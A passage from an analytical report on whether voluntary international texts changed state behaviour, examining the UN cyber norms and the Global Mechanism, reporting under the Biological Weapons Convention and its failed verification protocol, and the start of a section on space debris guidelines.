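These routes may all spread only practices that powerful states already wanted. Victor's own examples are good evidence for this objection. Defenders cite Europe's first limit on sulphur dioxide as a weak agreement that grew stronger. It required countries to cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels within eight years. Several had met the target almost as soon as they signed in 1985, because they were already regulating sulphur to clean up city air. Similarly, the United States led the 1972 convention against dumping highly radioactive waste at sea after passing its own law on the subject. Scores of other countries that joined had never planned to dump any.

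The same doubt applies to voluntary climate pledges. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate* reports that experts in many countries outside the OECD consider their governments' pledges both ambitious and credible. This suggests that these governments increasingly see climate action as a domestic opportunity. If so, they might have acted without an international agreement.

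Defenders can reply that a text that only records the leaders' existing policy may still affect others. The members of the dumping convention later extended its ban to low-level waste, so the original text did not limit what they could agree to later. Powerful states also cannot always control the effects of what they sign. Helsinki caused trouble for the Soviet Union, and Abbott and Snidal note that American negotiators had also underestimated its long-term significance.

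This reply is stronger for public criticism than for licences and statutes. Critics can use a text against an unwilling government, but a regulator usually needs that government's support. If a powerful state opposes a rule, its own regulators are unlikely to adopt it, and foreign regulators can reach its companies only when those companies want to sell or operate in the regulators' countries.

### Predictions and deadlines

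A theory of slow influence needs deadlines, because its supporters could otherwise answer every failure by asking for more time. European governments took six years to get from their general agreement on air pollution to a limit on sulphur. Fourteen years separated the Helsinki Final Act from the revolutions of 1989, whatever part it played in them. The deadlines below are rough estimates based on such cases:

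| Route | Evidence to look for | Years after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | The same wording or threshold in the rules of countries that did not sponsor the text | 5 |
| Reporting | Named officials, more complete reports, and corrections after others have reviewed them | 5 |
| Statutes, licences and standards | Rules that cite the text, and cases in which a regulator or insurer refused approval because of them | 10 |
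| Public criticism | Campaigns or legal challenges that rely on the text, followed by a change of policy | 15 |
| Draft for a treaty | Binding rules that reuse the text and demand more | 15 |

The fairest test of whether a text changes practice is how it affects states that resisted it or ignored the problem beforehand, because its sponsors would act much the same without it. If the text's defenders are right, some of these states should change their practice after adoption and cite the text as a reason. The sceptics have the better explanation if only the sponsors change.

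As of the end of 2026, the Biological Weapons Convention's reporting measures are 40 years old, the space debris guidelines 19 and the UN cyber norms 11. The General Assembly's first resolutions on AI are less than three years old, so it is too early to say they have failed any of these tests.

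## Whether the UN cyber norms restrained states

The UN cyber norms are a difficult test of whether a voluntary text can restrain states, because they depend on the governments with the most capable hackers leaving certain targets alone, and those governments do most of their hacking in secret.

### From a treaty proposal to a permanent forum

The UN talks began in 1998, when Russia proposed a binding agreement on cybersecurity. James Lewis, an American analyst who advised the 2015 expert group, writes in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that Russia wanted to stop the United States from developing a military technology in which Russia lagged far behind. When the proposal did not win consensus, Russia suggested a group of governmental experts, a small body of officials from selected countries that studies a subject and reports by consensus. The first such group on cybersecurity met in 2004 and failed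 because the United States opposed its conclusions.

*Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) recounts that the second group agreed in 2010 on little more than the need to keep talking about norms. The third concluded in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace. The fourth, which included American, Russian and Chinese experts, wrote the 11 norms in June 2015. According to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got the norms it wanted on critical infrastructure, meaning services the public depends on, such as electricity and water.

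A fifth expert group broke up in June 2017 because its members could not agree on how the law of self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. The following year the Assembly voted to set up both another expert group, which the United States wanted, and a working group open to all member states, which Russia wanted. Both reached consensus in 2021. The experts wrote guidance on how to carry out each of the 11 norms, and the working group recommended that governments survey their own progress.

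A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. Most states that spoke wanted to carry out the existing norms, but Russia and a few others wanted new or binding rules, and this dispute took up much of the group's time. Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored Russia's outline of a convention. Kastelic found no state on record as opposing the existing norms, though Cuba and Iran questioned their legitimacy.

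The group adopted its report by consensus on 11 July 2025. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states reaffirmed the 11 norms, added none, and agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Lewis regards the 2015 agreement as the high point of the process. Paul Meyer, a retired Canadian ambassador, welcomed the new forum but judged in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced the work on norms.

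### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The Mechanism works in five-year cycles and takes all its decisions by consensus. At its first session, on 30 and 31 March 2026, states elected El Salvador to chair it for two years. Russia, with Iran's support, insisted that the agendas and recommendations of the Mechanism's two thematic groups also require consensus, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that delegations left without agreeing on the agenda for July or on who would lead the groups.

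Member states adopted the agenda when they met again on 20 July. The chair chose Australia and Egypt to lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on helping countries build their defences. Nicaragua, Venezuela and others argued that such appointments needed a formal decision by the members. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes the week, in which delegations discussed ransomware, undersea cables, criminal groups that work for governments, and AI tools that find software flaws faster. Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

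States also argued about who may attend. Any member can object to the accreditation of a company, university or campaign group. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts protested against an "unprecedented number of objections". Some governments replied that objections are within the rules and keep politics out of the discussion.

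Since July the chair has assembled a pool of experts and circulated questions for the thematic groups. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. In its first nine months, the Mechanism settled most of its procedure but agreed on nothing new about how states should behave.

### What the eleven norms ask

Most of the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describe actions a competent government would want to take anyway, such as protecting its own critical infrastructure, taking reasonable steps to keep hidden functions out of technology products, encouraging people to report software flaws, and respecting human rights online.

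Other norms concern cooperation. States should share information, help prosecute criminals and terrorists, and respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure. After an incident, they should consider all the relevant information, including how hard it is to identify an attacker. Following these norms takes some staff time and occasionally requires a government to act against hackers it would rather leave alone. The experts recognised that some developing countries did not yet have the means to carry them out.

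The demanding norms are about attacks. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. They should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks, or use their own teams for malicious purposes abroad. The most important norm, listed as (f), protects critical infrastructure. Its wording is exact, and nearly every phrase leaves a government some room:

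| Wording of norm (f) | Room it leaves |
|---|---|
| A state "should not conduct or knowingly support" | A government can deny that it knew what hackers were doing |
| "ICT activity contrary to its obligations under international law" | A government that considers its operation lawful can regard the norm as irrelevant |
| "that intentionally damages critical infrastructure" | Damage that spreads by accident, and spying that breaks nothing |
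| "or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure" | Malware that sits unused in a network |
| "to provide services to the public" | Systems that serve only the armed forces or a private owner |

The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. In the 2025 report, states agreed that each of them decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A government could designate almost everything, or it could keep its list secret to avoid revealing targets, in which case an attacker could say it did not know what was on the list.

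The reference to international law matters most. Elsewhere in the 2015 report, the experts wrote that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit action" that is otherwise lawful, so norm (f) forbids only what the law already forbids. Governments disagree about what that is. France holds that a cyber intrusion can violate sovereignty in itself, while the United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule of this kind for cyber operations. If one state's hackers shut down the cranes at another state's port for a day without breaking anything, France could consider the operation a breach of the norm and the United Kingdom, depending on the circumstances, might not.

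Only 37 states had published a position on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

### What states left out

The norms do not address espionage, which is what most state hackers spend their time on, and UN talks routinely exclude the subject. In his RUSI article, Lewis names crime, espionage and warfare as the main problems of cybersecurity and argues that the UN groups tackled none of them. Cybercrime went to a different part of the UN, which produced a binding convention. The experts dealt with offensive operations only in general terms, because no major power was willing to give up such operations.

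Russia and China resisted direct references to the laws of armed conflict, arguing that such references would make war in cyberspace seem legitimate. Some Western governments did not mind the resulting deadlock, since it left them free to operate. Leaving out the hardest subjects made agreement possible, but it also let governments comply with every norm while continuing most of their existing operations.

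Soon after the experts finished, Meyer also pointed out in ICT4Peace's *Another Year, Another GGE* (2015) that readers might infer from the ban on emergency response teams attacking other countries that every other part of a government may do so. Similarly, asking states to prevent the "proliferation" of malicious tools leaves them free to develop and use their own. He doubted that the experts intended this.

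The later talks on confidence-building measures also left states free to keep their cyber capabilities secret. A few states suggested that governments disclose some information about these capabilities, but no other state took up the idea, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026). The eight measures states adopted include holding seminars, exchanging views and sharing national strategies.

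### Conduct after 2015

The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report on 23 December 2015 (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts*, 2017). On the same day, hackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia, whose expert had helped write the norms six months before the attack, denies responsibility.

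Russia could have argued that norm (f) did not rule out the attack, because it was already in conflict with Ukraine and the laws of war permit attacks on some power supplies that serve an army. But it did not defend the operation on any grounds, and denied responsibility instead. The denial could mean that Russia recognised a standard it didn't want to be seen breaking. It could equally mean that Russia wanted to avoid sanctions and prosecutions, since states denied secret operations long before there were cyber norms.

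In June 2017, four days after the last meeting of the failed expert group, hackers distributed the NotPetya malware through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It spread from Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others, and US officials put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States, the United Kingdom and several allies blamed the Russian military in February 2018. Much of the damage outside Ukraine was probably accidental, so the norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure might not cover it, but that norm does apply to the original attack, which disrupted Ukrainian banks, transport and government offices. Hiding malware in a software update also goes against the norm on the supply chain.

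The qualifiers matter more for malware that has not been activated. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, in sectors such as energy, water and transport. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied it. In 2019, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. President Trump called the report untrue. Such code doesn't damage or impair anything until someone activates it. Lewis therefore proposes a new norm against placing malware in other countries' infrastructure in peacetime, which would be unnecessary if the existing norms clearly covered it.

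These cases show that states accused of serious attacks did not treat the norms as a barrier, but they cannot show how often states held back. To measure that, researchers need a count of operations over time. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, keeps a tracker of state operations since 2005. By the early 2020s it had linked 34 countries to such operations and attributed 77 per cent of the operations to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The tracker, like every available count, includes only operations that somebody discovered, attributed and made public. Western security companies, whose customers are mostly Western, do much of that work, so operations by Western governments are probably under-represented.

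Better detection can also hide a decline in operations. Suppose states ran 200 operations in one year and investigators exposed a fifth of them, recording 40. Ten years later, states run only 150, but investigators expose two-fifths, so the recorded total rises to 60. A rising count therefore cannot prove that the norms failed, and the count could also fall just because hackers had become harder to catch.

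Governments have described the problem in increasingly serious terms. In 2015 the experts reported a "dramatic increase" in malicious incidents and thought it increasingly likely that states would use cyber operations in future conflicts. By 2025 all UN member states noted a continuing increase, expressed serious concern about attacks on critical infrastructure, and recorded that cyber operations had already taken place in several conflicts. Lewis estimates that as many as fifty countries may have offensive cyber capabilities, and thinks governments have grown used to violations of their sovereignty.

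Cyberattacks might have been worse without the norms. Few have caused lasting physical destruction or deaths on a large scale, but fear of retaliation, the technical difficulty of such attacks and the greater usefulness of spying would explain this equally well. No published evidence shows a government cancelling an operation because of norm (f).

### The contact directory and other results

The clearest product of the UN talks is a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident, which took more than a decade to create. An expert group mentioned national contact points in 2013, and the 2015 group proposed a directory. In 2022 states agreed to set it up, and they launched it in May 2024 with contacts from 92 countries. By October 2025 over three-fifths of the UN's members had joined, more than 120 countries according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global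 Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

Every six months the UN emails the directory's contacts to see who answers. The instructions for the first test gave them 24 hours to reply. In March 2025 officials practised using the directory in simulated incidents. Dominioni attributes the directory's acceptance to a step-by-step approach. China and the United States both raised concerns at first. Proposals for exercises won little support on their own, but more when delegations presented them as ways to make the directory work.

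The UN process produced the directory, which had earlier models in the contact networks of regional organisations in Europe, Southeast Asia and the Americas. Many computer emergency teams also already knew one another. The directory therefore adds most for countries outside those networks and for pairs of countries in different regions. Its documented uses so far are tests and exercises, and it is unknown whether rivals would call each other in a real crisis and believe what they heard.

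Each additional channel also adds work for small governments. In July 2026 Vanuatu told the Global Mechanism that it supported the directory wholeheartedly, but that the same handful of officials had to operate every network at once. It said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", according to a United Nations transcript. States have still not agreed on a standard form for messages.

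Lewis is more dismissive and considers the UN's measures largely symbolic. He argues that Cold War measures worked because the countries most likely to fight each other exchanged facts about troops and exercises, whereas most UN members are unlikely to attack anyone with cyber operations. His criticism is fair about war between major powers, but a small country trying to trace an attack through servers on another continent may still find a working telephone number useful.

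Russia has supported the institutions around the norms in ways that did not require it to give up any cyber operation. It has pressed for improvements to the directory, paid for the 2025 UNIDIR event on how to develop it, and submitted a review of how its national legislation complies with the norms.

Training is another visible result. The experts put it on the agenda in 2010 because their South African colleague insisted on it, and it has since become one of the main activities of the UN process. The UN and Singapore run a fellowship for officials, and donor governments have paid for women from other countries to join the negotiations. In 2025, states agreed to build an online portal for training and cooperation, but only to keep discussing a fund. Better-trained officials can make attacks less damaging even if no attacker shows restraint, but there is no global measure of how much the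 training has achieved.

Some governments have brought the norms into their domestic arrangements. Brazil, Costa Rica, Kenya and Sri Lanka described such efforts to the working group, and Southeast Asian states have been developing their own checklist. The UN's checklist is voluntary and unfinished. Lewis considers it undemanding, with steps such as acknowledging that a message has arrived.

The published positions on international law are more clearly linked to the UN. The Assembly asked the expert group of 2019–2021 to collect national views, and 15 governments contributed to the resulting volume. In total, 37 governments have published positions, still under a fifth of the UN's membership, and a position paper does not bind a government to act on it. But each paper makes it harder for a government to claim later that the law is too unclear to judge its conduct, and courts and other states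 can quote it.

Governments also cite the norms when they accuse other states of allowing or carrying out cyberattacks. In July 2021 the European Union blamed hackers operating from China for attacks that exploited Microsoft's email software. It said the attacks contradicted norms that all UN members had endorsed, and urged China not to let its territory be used in this way. China rejected the accusation. Accused states can cite the UN texts too. The 2015 UN experts' report says that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", but governments rarely want to publish the intelligence behind their accusations.

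### The US–China pledge

The UN norms can be compared with the pledge that presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of companies. That pledge left both countries free to spy for national security. Each government could also hurt the other economically, and the United States had been preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 groups that it believed were working in China or for Chinese interests. FireEye had seen their successful break-ins fall by about 90 per cent over two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it.

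By then, the US had already indicted the five Chinese officers, in May 2014. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their scattered cyber units under tighter control, while his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private buyers. FireEye thought both these reforms and American pressure had contributed to the fall. Hackers may also have become fewer but more skilful, in which case part of the fall would reflect intrusions the company no longer detected.

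The pledge may have helped keep the numbers low for a while, but this is uncertain because another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies from the day after the announcement. Accounts also differ on when the agreement broke down. Lewis writes that it collapsed within a few months. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China was by then well outside its terms, and US prosecutors charged two more alleged Chinese hackers the following month. The later date may reflect when Washington chose to complain, since Lewis writes that Chinese groups had resumed hacking without any American objection.

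He traces the failure partly to the wording. Both governments thought they could spy on companies for national security, but China counted building its technological base as part of national security. Private hackers whom Beijing could not or would not control added to the thefts.

This case supports the sceptics. The largest measured change in state hacking followed criminal charges and came alongside a threat of sanctions, and it faded as relations worsened and the pressure changed. Although the pledge was narrower and clearer than norm (f), it still left room for the parties to disagree about what they had promised. The G20's endorsement two months later widened support for the pledge, but nobody has shown that the endorsement reduced theft by any other country.

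### Where an effect is visible

The UN process has had its clearest effect on institutions. Without it there would be no Global Mechanism and no worldwide directory of contacts, although regional contacts would exist. It has also affected national rules, but unevenly. A few governments have used the norms to organise their policies, while many more would have written cybersecurity laws anyway because criminals were attacking their hospitals and banks.

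Governments now report more to the UN, including their strategies, their laws and sometimes their legal views, but not the operations that the norms are meant to restrain. No one at the UN checks what they submit.

The evidence on state conduct favours the sceptics. Norm (f) came closest to calling on capable states to give up something valuable, but the states accused of the most serious attacks carried on. There is no documented case of a state that resisted the norm, later changed its operations and gave the norm as its reason. Governments report that harm has grown, but the numbers of connected devices and criminal gangs have grown too, so the increase is weak evidence either way about the norms' effect.

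## Whether reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention built confidence

Unlike the cyber norms, the central rule of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is legally binding. Members may never develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, and must destroy any they have. But the treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, provides no inspections or other routine way to check that members obey it. Since 1987 members have tried to fill part of this gap with annual reports, which they introduced by consensus and which the treaty does not mention.

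### A ban without inspectors

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organisation with its own inspectors, but the BWC has only a small support unit in Geneva. Members created the unit in 2006 and decided in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025).

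By the second review conference, in 1986, members had reason to distrust one another. In 1979 anthrax had killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The conference agreed on four exchanges of information, to be made every year, to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts designed the reporting forms in 1987, and the third review conference added subjects in 1991.

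A government that completes every form today describes:

- its highest-security laboratories and its biological defence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its policy on publishing research
- its relevant laws and regulations
- any offensive or defensive programmes it has run since 1946
- its plants for making human vaccines

A cover sheet on the reporting forms lets a member country tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each subject. The forms leave out animal vaccine plants, military work in other countries, most laboratories below the highest security level, and much of the university and company research that has grown since the 1980s. Members last revised the forms in 2011, when they made small changes and dropped a form on contacts between scientists.

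Members have disagreed for almost 40 years about whether they have to file. The 1986 conference agreed by consensus to call the measures "politically binding", but some governments take this to mean that filing is obligatory and others that it is voluntary. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, found strong support for both readings. Some interviewees argued that because members adopted the measures by consensus, the measures have the same standing as decisions on budget contributions, which nobody treats as optional.

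### Participation since 1987

In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed a return. The support unit has received more than 2,300 returns since 1987. Roughly 500 arrived between 2021 and August 2025, so the average for the first 34 years was little more than 50 a year. Participation has since risen, according to the support unit's figures and *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) from CBW Events, a specialist service whose author, Richard Guthrie, reports daily from BWC meetings.

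| Year | Returns | Members | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2020, yearly average | Just over 50 | Rising | Under half in every year |
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, up to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

By mid-August 2025, the unit had received 14 more returns than at the same point in 2024, which suggested that the year would set a new record. Governments have also become more punctual, with 67 meeting the 15 April deadline in 2025, compared with 39 in 2020.

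Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, attributes the rise largely to training. In a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), he said the unit had run 55 training activities since 2022 for 1,888 people from 145 member states. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. A first return takes the most work because someone has to find out which ministries and laboratories hold the information, but governments that file one tend to continue. Of the 128 members that had filed for the first time by 2020, 88 then filed in at least half of the following years.

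This supports Chayes and Chayes, who thought governments more often lack the means to comply than the will. It also shows that governments in a voluntary system can go a long time without those means. Donors fund most of the training, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the funding stopped.

Every member can read all the returns, but most are closed to the public, because a return is published only if the member that submitted it agrees. In 2023, 31 of 104 were public, by a Johns Hopkins count that leaves out duplicate versions. In 2025 about 35 per cent were public. Not every member submitted a return, so outside researchers could read returns from roughly one member in five.

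### What officials do with the returns

Between May 2023 and January 2024, the Johns Hopkins team held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Thirty-eight of the people worked on or with national delegations, and the other 15 were independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals. They sorted what people said under 73 headings and looked for subjects that came up in at least ten interviews, or that one of the two groups discussed much more than the other.

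The sample leans towards governments that take the reporting system seriously. Of the 23 delegation interviews, 17 were with countries that file regularly and only one was with a country that had never filed. The study is therefore better evidence of what participating countries think than of why others don't file. The support unit has also learned little from the countries that don't file about their reasons.

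Many delegations said their governments benefited from preparing a return. Officials learned which agencies ran which laboratories, met the people responsible and noticed gaps in their laws. Poorer countries used returns to look for partners and assistance, and donors used them to see where help might be useful. Some governments read the returns of neighbours, countries with similar programmes, or countries they suspected of prohibited work.

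Interviewees generally thought the returns helped build confidence in compliance, but many worried about inaccurate or missing information. Some said governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything not already available elsewhere. Some errors are innocent, because countries define "biodefence" differently or lack the staff to check their figures, but nobody is responsible for distinguishing these from deliberate errors. A few delegations had privately raised questions with another government, but members have no agreed procedure for doing so, and several interviewees feared that such a procedure would feel like an audit and drive countries away.

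The returns also receive little analysis. The support unit may count them but has no mandate to assess their contents. Governments can file in any of the UN's six official languages, and one person recalled an estimate that translating everything by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the convention's budget. An online platform introduced in 2024 offers machine translation, but only for public returns, because the translation relies on outside software.

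In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who prepare returns or coordinate BWC work. Twenty-nine per cent never looked at other countries' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did, 34 per cent sometimes did, and 7 per cent, or about four people, did so regularly. Still, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the returns together, which members do not currently do. The poll was informal, and intelligence analysts may read returns that these officials do not.

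Defenders of consensus texts expect reporting to change practice through officials' routines. If it does, members should name responsible officials, submit fuller reports and correct them after others have reviewed them. Members decided only in 2006, almost 20 years after the first reports, that each should name a national contact point. Corrections after review are still rare enough that the Johns Hopkins team recommends creating a way to request them. Shearer and colleagues, who are more critical than many of the people they interviewed, write that the measures have had no meaningful effect on confidence in compliance, although they think better analysis could change that.

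### What the Soviet returns concealed

A return can build confidence only if a government with something to hide would be likely to file a different one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. Suppose also that nine in ten honest governments would file a return with nothing suspicious in it, and so would eight in ten dishonest ones. Receiving such a return should lower the analyst's estimate only to 9 per cent. A clean inspection would lower it to about 5 per cent if inspectors could expose half of all secret programmes and never accused an innocent country.

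For a few years, the Soviet Union took part in the information exchange while running perhaps the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia told the BWC working group in August 2025 that it had taken part every year since 1987. The Soviet government had begun a large expansion of the programme in the early 1970s, although it was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

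The Soviet Union's returns did not expose its biological weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American officials confronted Moscow the next year and visited four sites in January 1991. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992, and in May he acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

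That year Russia also filed the new form on past programmes, which members had agreed on only months earlier. In it, Russia admitted to an offensive programme that had lasted from 1946, which is just the earliest year the form covers, to March 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. The form gave Russia an official place to make this admission, but the defector's evidence, Western pressure and the collapse of the Soviet state explain it much better than an agreement to exchange forms.

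The admission was also incomplete. British and American officials thought it understated the scale of the programme, and in September 1992 the three governments agreed to visit one another's facilities. The visits lapsed in the mid-1990s without Western experts gaining access to Russia's main military institutes. The United States maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme and that its returns have never shown what became of the old one. Russia denies having such a programme.

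Democracies have also left projects out of their returns. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects that the government had not declared. The government considered the projects defensive and therefore legal, but the returns were supposed to reduce ambiguity about whether such work was defensive.

Feakes told members in 2025 that the returns were never designed to assess compliance and cannot replace verification. On that view, it is unfair to blame the returns for missing a hidden programme. They can still, for example, reassure a government that might otherwise misread the purpose of an honest neighbour's new laboratory. This benefit is smaller than the word "confidence" suggests, and it goes mostly to countries that already have little reason to fear each other.

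### The protocol that failed in 2001

The review conference that expanded the forms in 1991 also asked government experts to study whether verification was feasible. They reported in 1993, and negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches, and it would have created a new organisation to oversee the system.

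On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats but would expose companies' trade secrets and sensitive defence work. Their argument rested partly on the fact that a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon and can destroy the evidence quickly. Other delegations thought that imperfect checks would still make cheating riskier. China, Iran and several others also disliked parts of the text, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

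The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the American decision ended its work. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so under a different rule. They might have produced a treaty for willing countries, but it would not have covered the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme. Other governments could have cited the American absence as a reason to stay out. In December 2001 the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

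### The working group of 2022

Members put verification back on the agenda only in December 2022, when the ninth review conference created a working group by consensus. They asked the group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, preferably before the end of 2025, and gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. Besides reporting and verification, the group deals with two proposed bodies, one to advise on science and one to organise assistance to poorer members.

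The BWC Working Group missed the 2025 target with about half of its draft report agreed. During a week in February 2026, delegations raised the share with at least informal agreement from about 60 to 75 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) puts the share at 93.5 per cent by late August. These figures overstate how close the group is to success, because the remaining passages are among the hardest and every agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report.

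The reporting section was one of the last to gain full provisional agreement, on 21 August. Iran and the United States had both asked for more time that day, and the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, joked that the two had at last agreed on something. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the day-by-day record also shows the United States and others holding up particular passages:

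| Who | Position | Situation in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Wanted the group to consider its proposal for reports on military biological work abroad | Members had agreed on a compromise about changes to the forms |
| Iran | Repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation supported it | Most of the text had provisional agreement |
| United States | Wanted verification talks limited to the ban itself and the duty to destroy weapons | Members had agreed on most of the list of subjects |
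| United States | Opposed letting donors outside the membership, such as the EU, pay into an assistance fund | Unresolved |
| Exporting and importing countries | Disagreed about trade restrictions on biological equipment and materials | Partly resolved |

Distrust affected how people responded even to a request for more transparency, Russia's proposal on military work abroad. In 2022 Russia had accused the United States of running military biological activities in Ukraine, which Washington denied, and the Security Council voted down Russia's call for an investigation. Several people told the Johns Hopkins researchers they saw the proposal as political. One would have liked the information in principle but worried that Russia would use it for disinformation.

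Russia has also stopped the yearly meetings of members from doing much. It objects to the terms on which observers take part, and members cannot adopt rules of procedure until they agree on those terms. The 2025 meeting was due to last three days. According to the meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), members failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, but they set the dates for 2026 and adopted their report by consensus on the first day.

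Some delegations want the proposed bodies to decide only by consensus, while others fear that this would give each country a veto over scientific advice. Meyer set the question aside in August so that other work could continue. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. Meyer has warned that if the conference only starts a further process, some measures might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. After almost four years, the group has a nearly complete draft, but none of its measures is in operation.

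### Whether reporting displaced verification

Some members regard voluntary transparency measures as a distraction from binding verification. They can point to the years after 2001, when members discussed national laws, laboratory security and codes of conduct for scientists, and the returns attracted more attention because there was no protocol. Governments could show activity every year without accepting inspections.

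The order of events is evidence against a stronger version of this claim. Members submitted the first returns before the verification talks, and Shearer and colleagues cite earlier scholars who thought the poor quality of those returns gave members another reason to negotiate something mandatory. The United States rejected the protocol because of its views on the drawbacks and benefits of inspections, and did not argue that the annual forms were good enough. In the August 2025 debate, Russia, Iran, Switzerland and Panama said that reporting cannot replace verification.

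The opposing argument, that voluntary reporting was all governments could agree on, is convincing for 1986 and the years after 2001 but weaker for the 1990s. Governments completed the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its inspectors, in 1992, and they came close to agreeing on a biological protocol after six years of talks. The argument also does not explain why members have left the reporting forms almost unchanged since 1991, even though they could have improved them without settling the dispute about inspections.

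The hope of verification may be part of what has held back reporting. In August 2025 Iran called for a binding verification agreement and, in the same speech, asked the group to delete a proposed process for updating the forms, saying updates already happened without one. Switzerland argued that members should improve the returns now because they might need many years to agree on verification, if they ever did. Switzerland and Panama suggested that some of the voluntary forms could later become the basis for binding declarations, much as the negotiators of the 1990s had planned.

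## Whether the space debris guidelines changed what operators do

Researchers can check what operators do in orbit without relying on governments' own reports, because radars and telescopes track most objects wider than about 10 centimetres. Anyone with the data can see whether a dead satellite has come down. It is much harder to tell from these records why an operator acted as it did.

Space debris means any human-made object in orbit that no longer works, from spent rocket stages to fragments of exploded satellites. At orbital speed, even a small fragment can disable a satellite. Each collision creates more fragments, and in 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned that this could become a chain reaction.

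### From the agencies' text to the UN's

In 1993 the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Japan and Europe founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) to share research. By 2002 the committee had eleven members, including the Chinese and Indian agencies, and had agreed by consensus on a set of guidelines. Under the guidelines, operators should avoid shedding parts, prevent explosions and collisions, and move spacecraft out of crowded orbits when their missions end.

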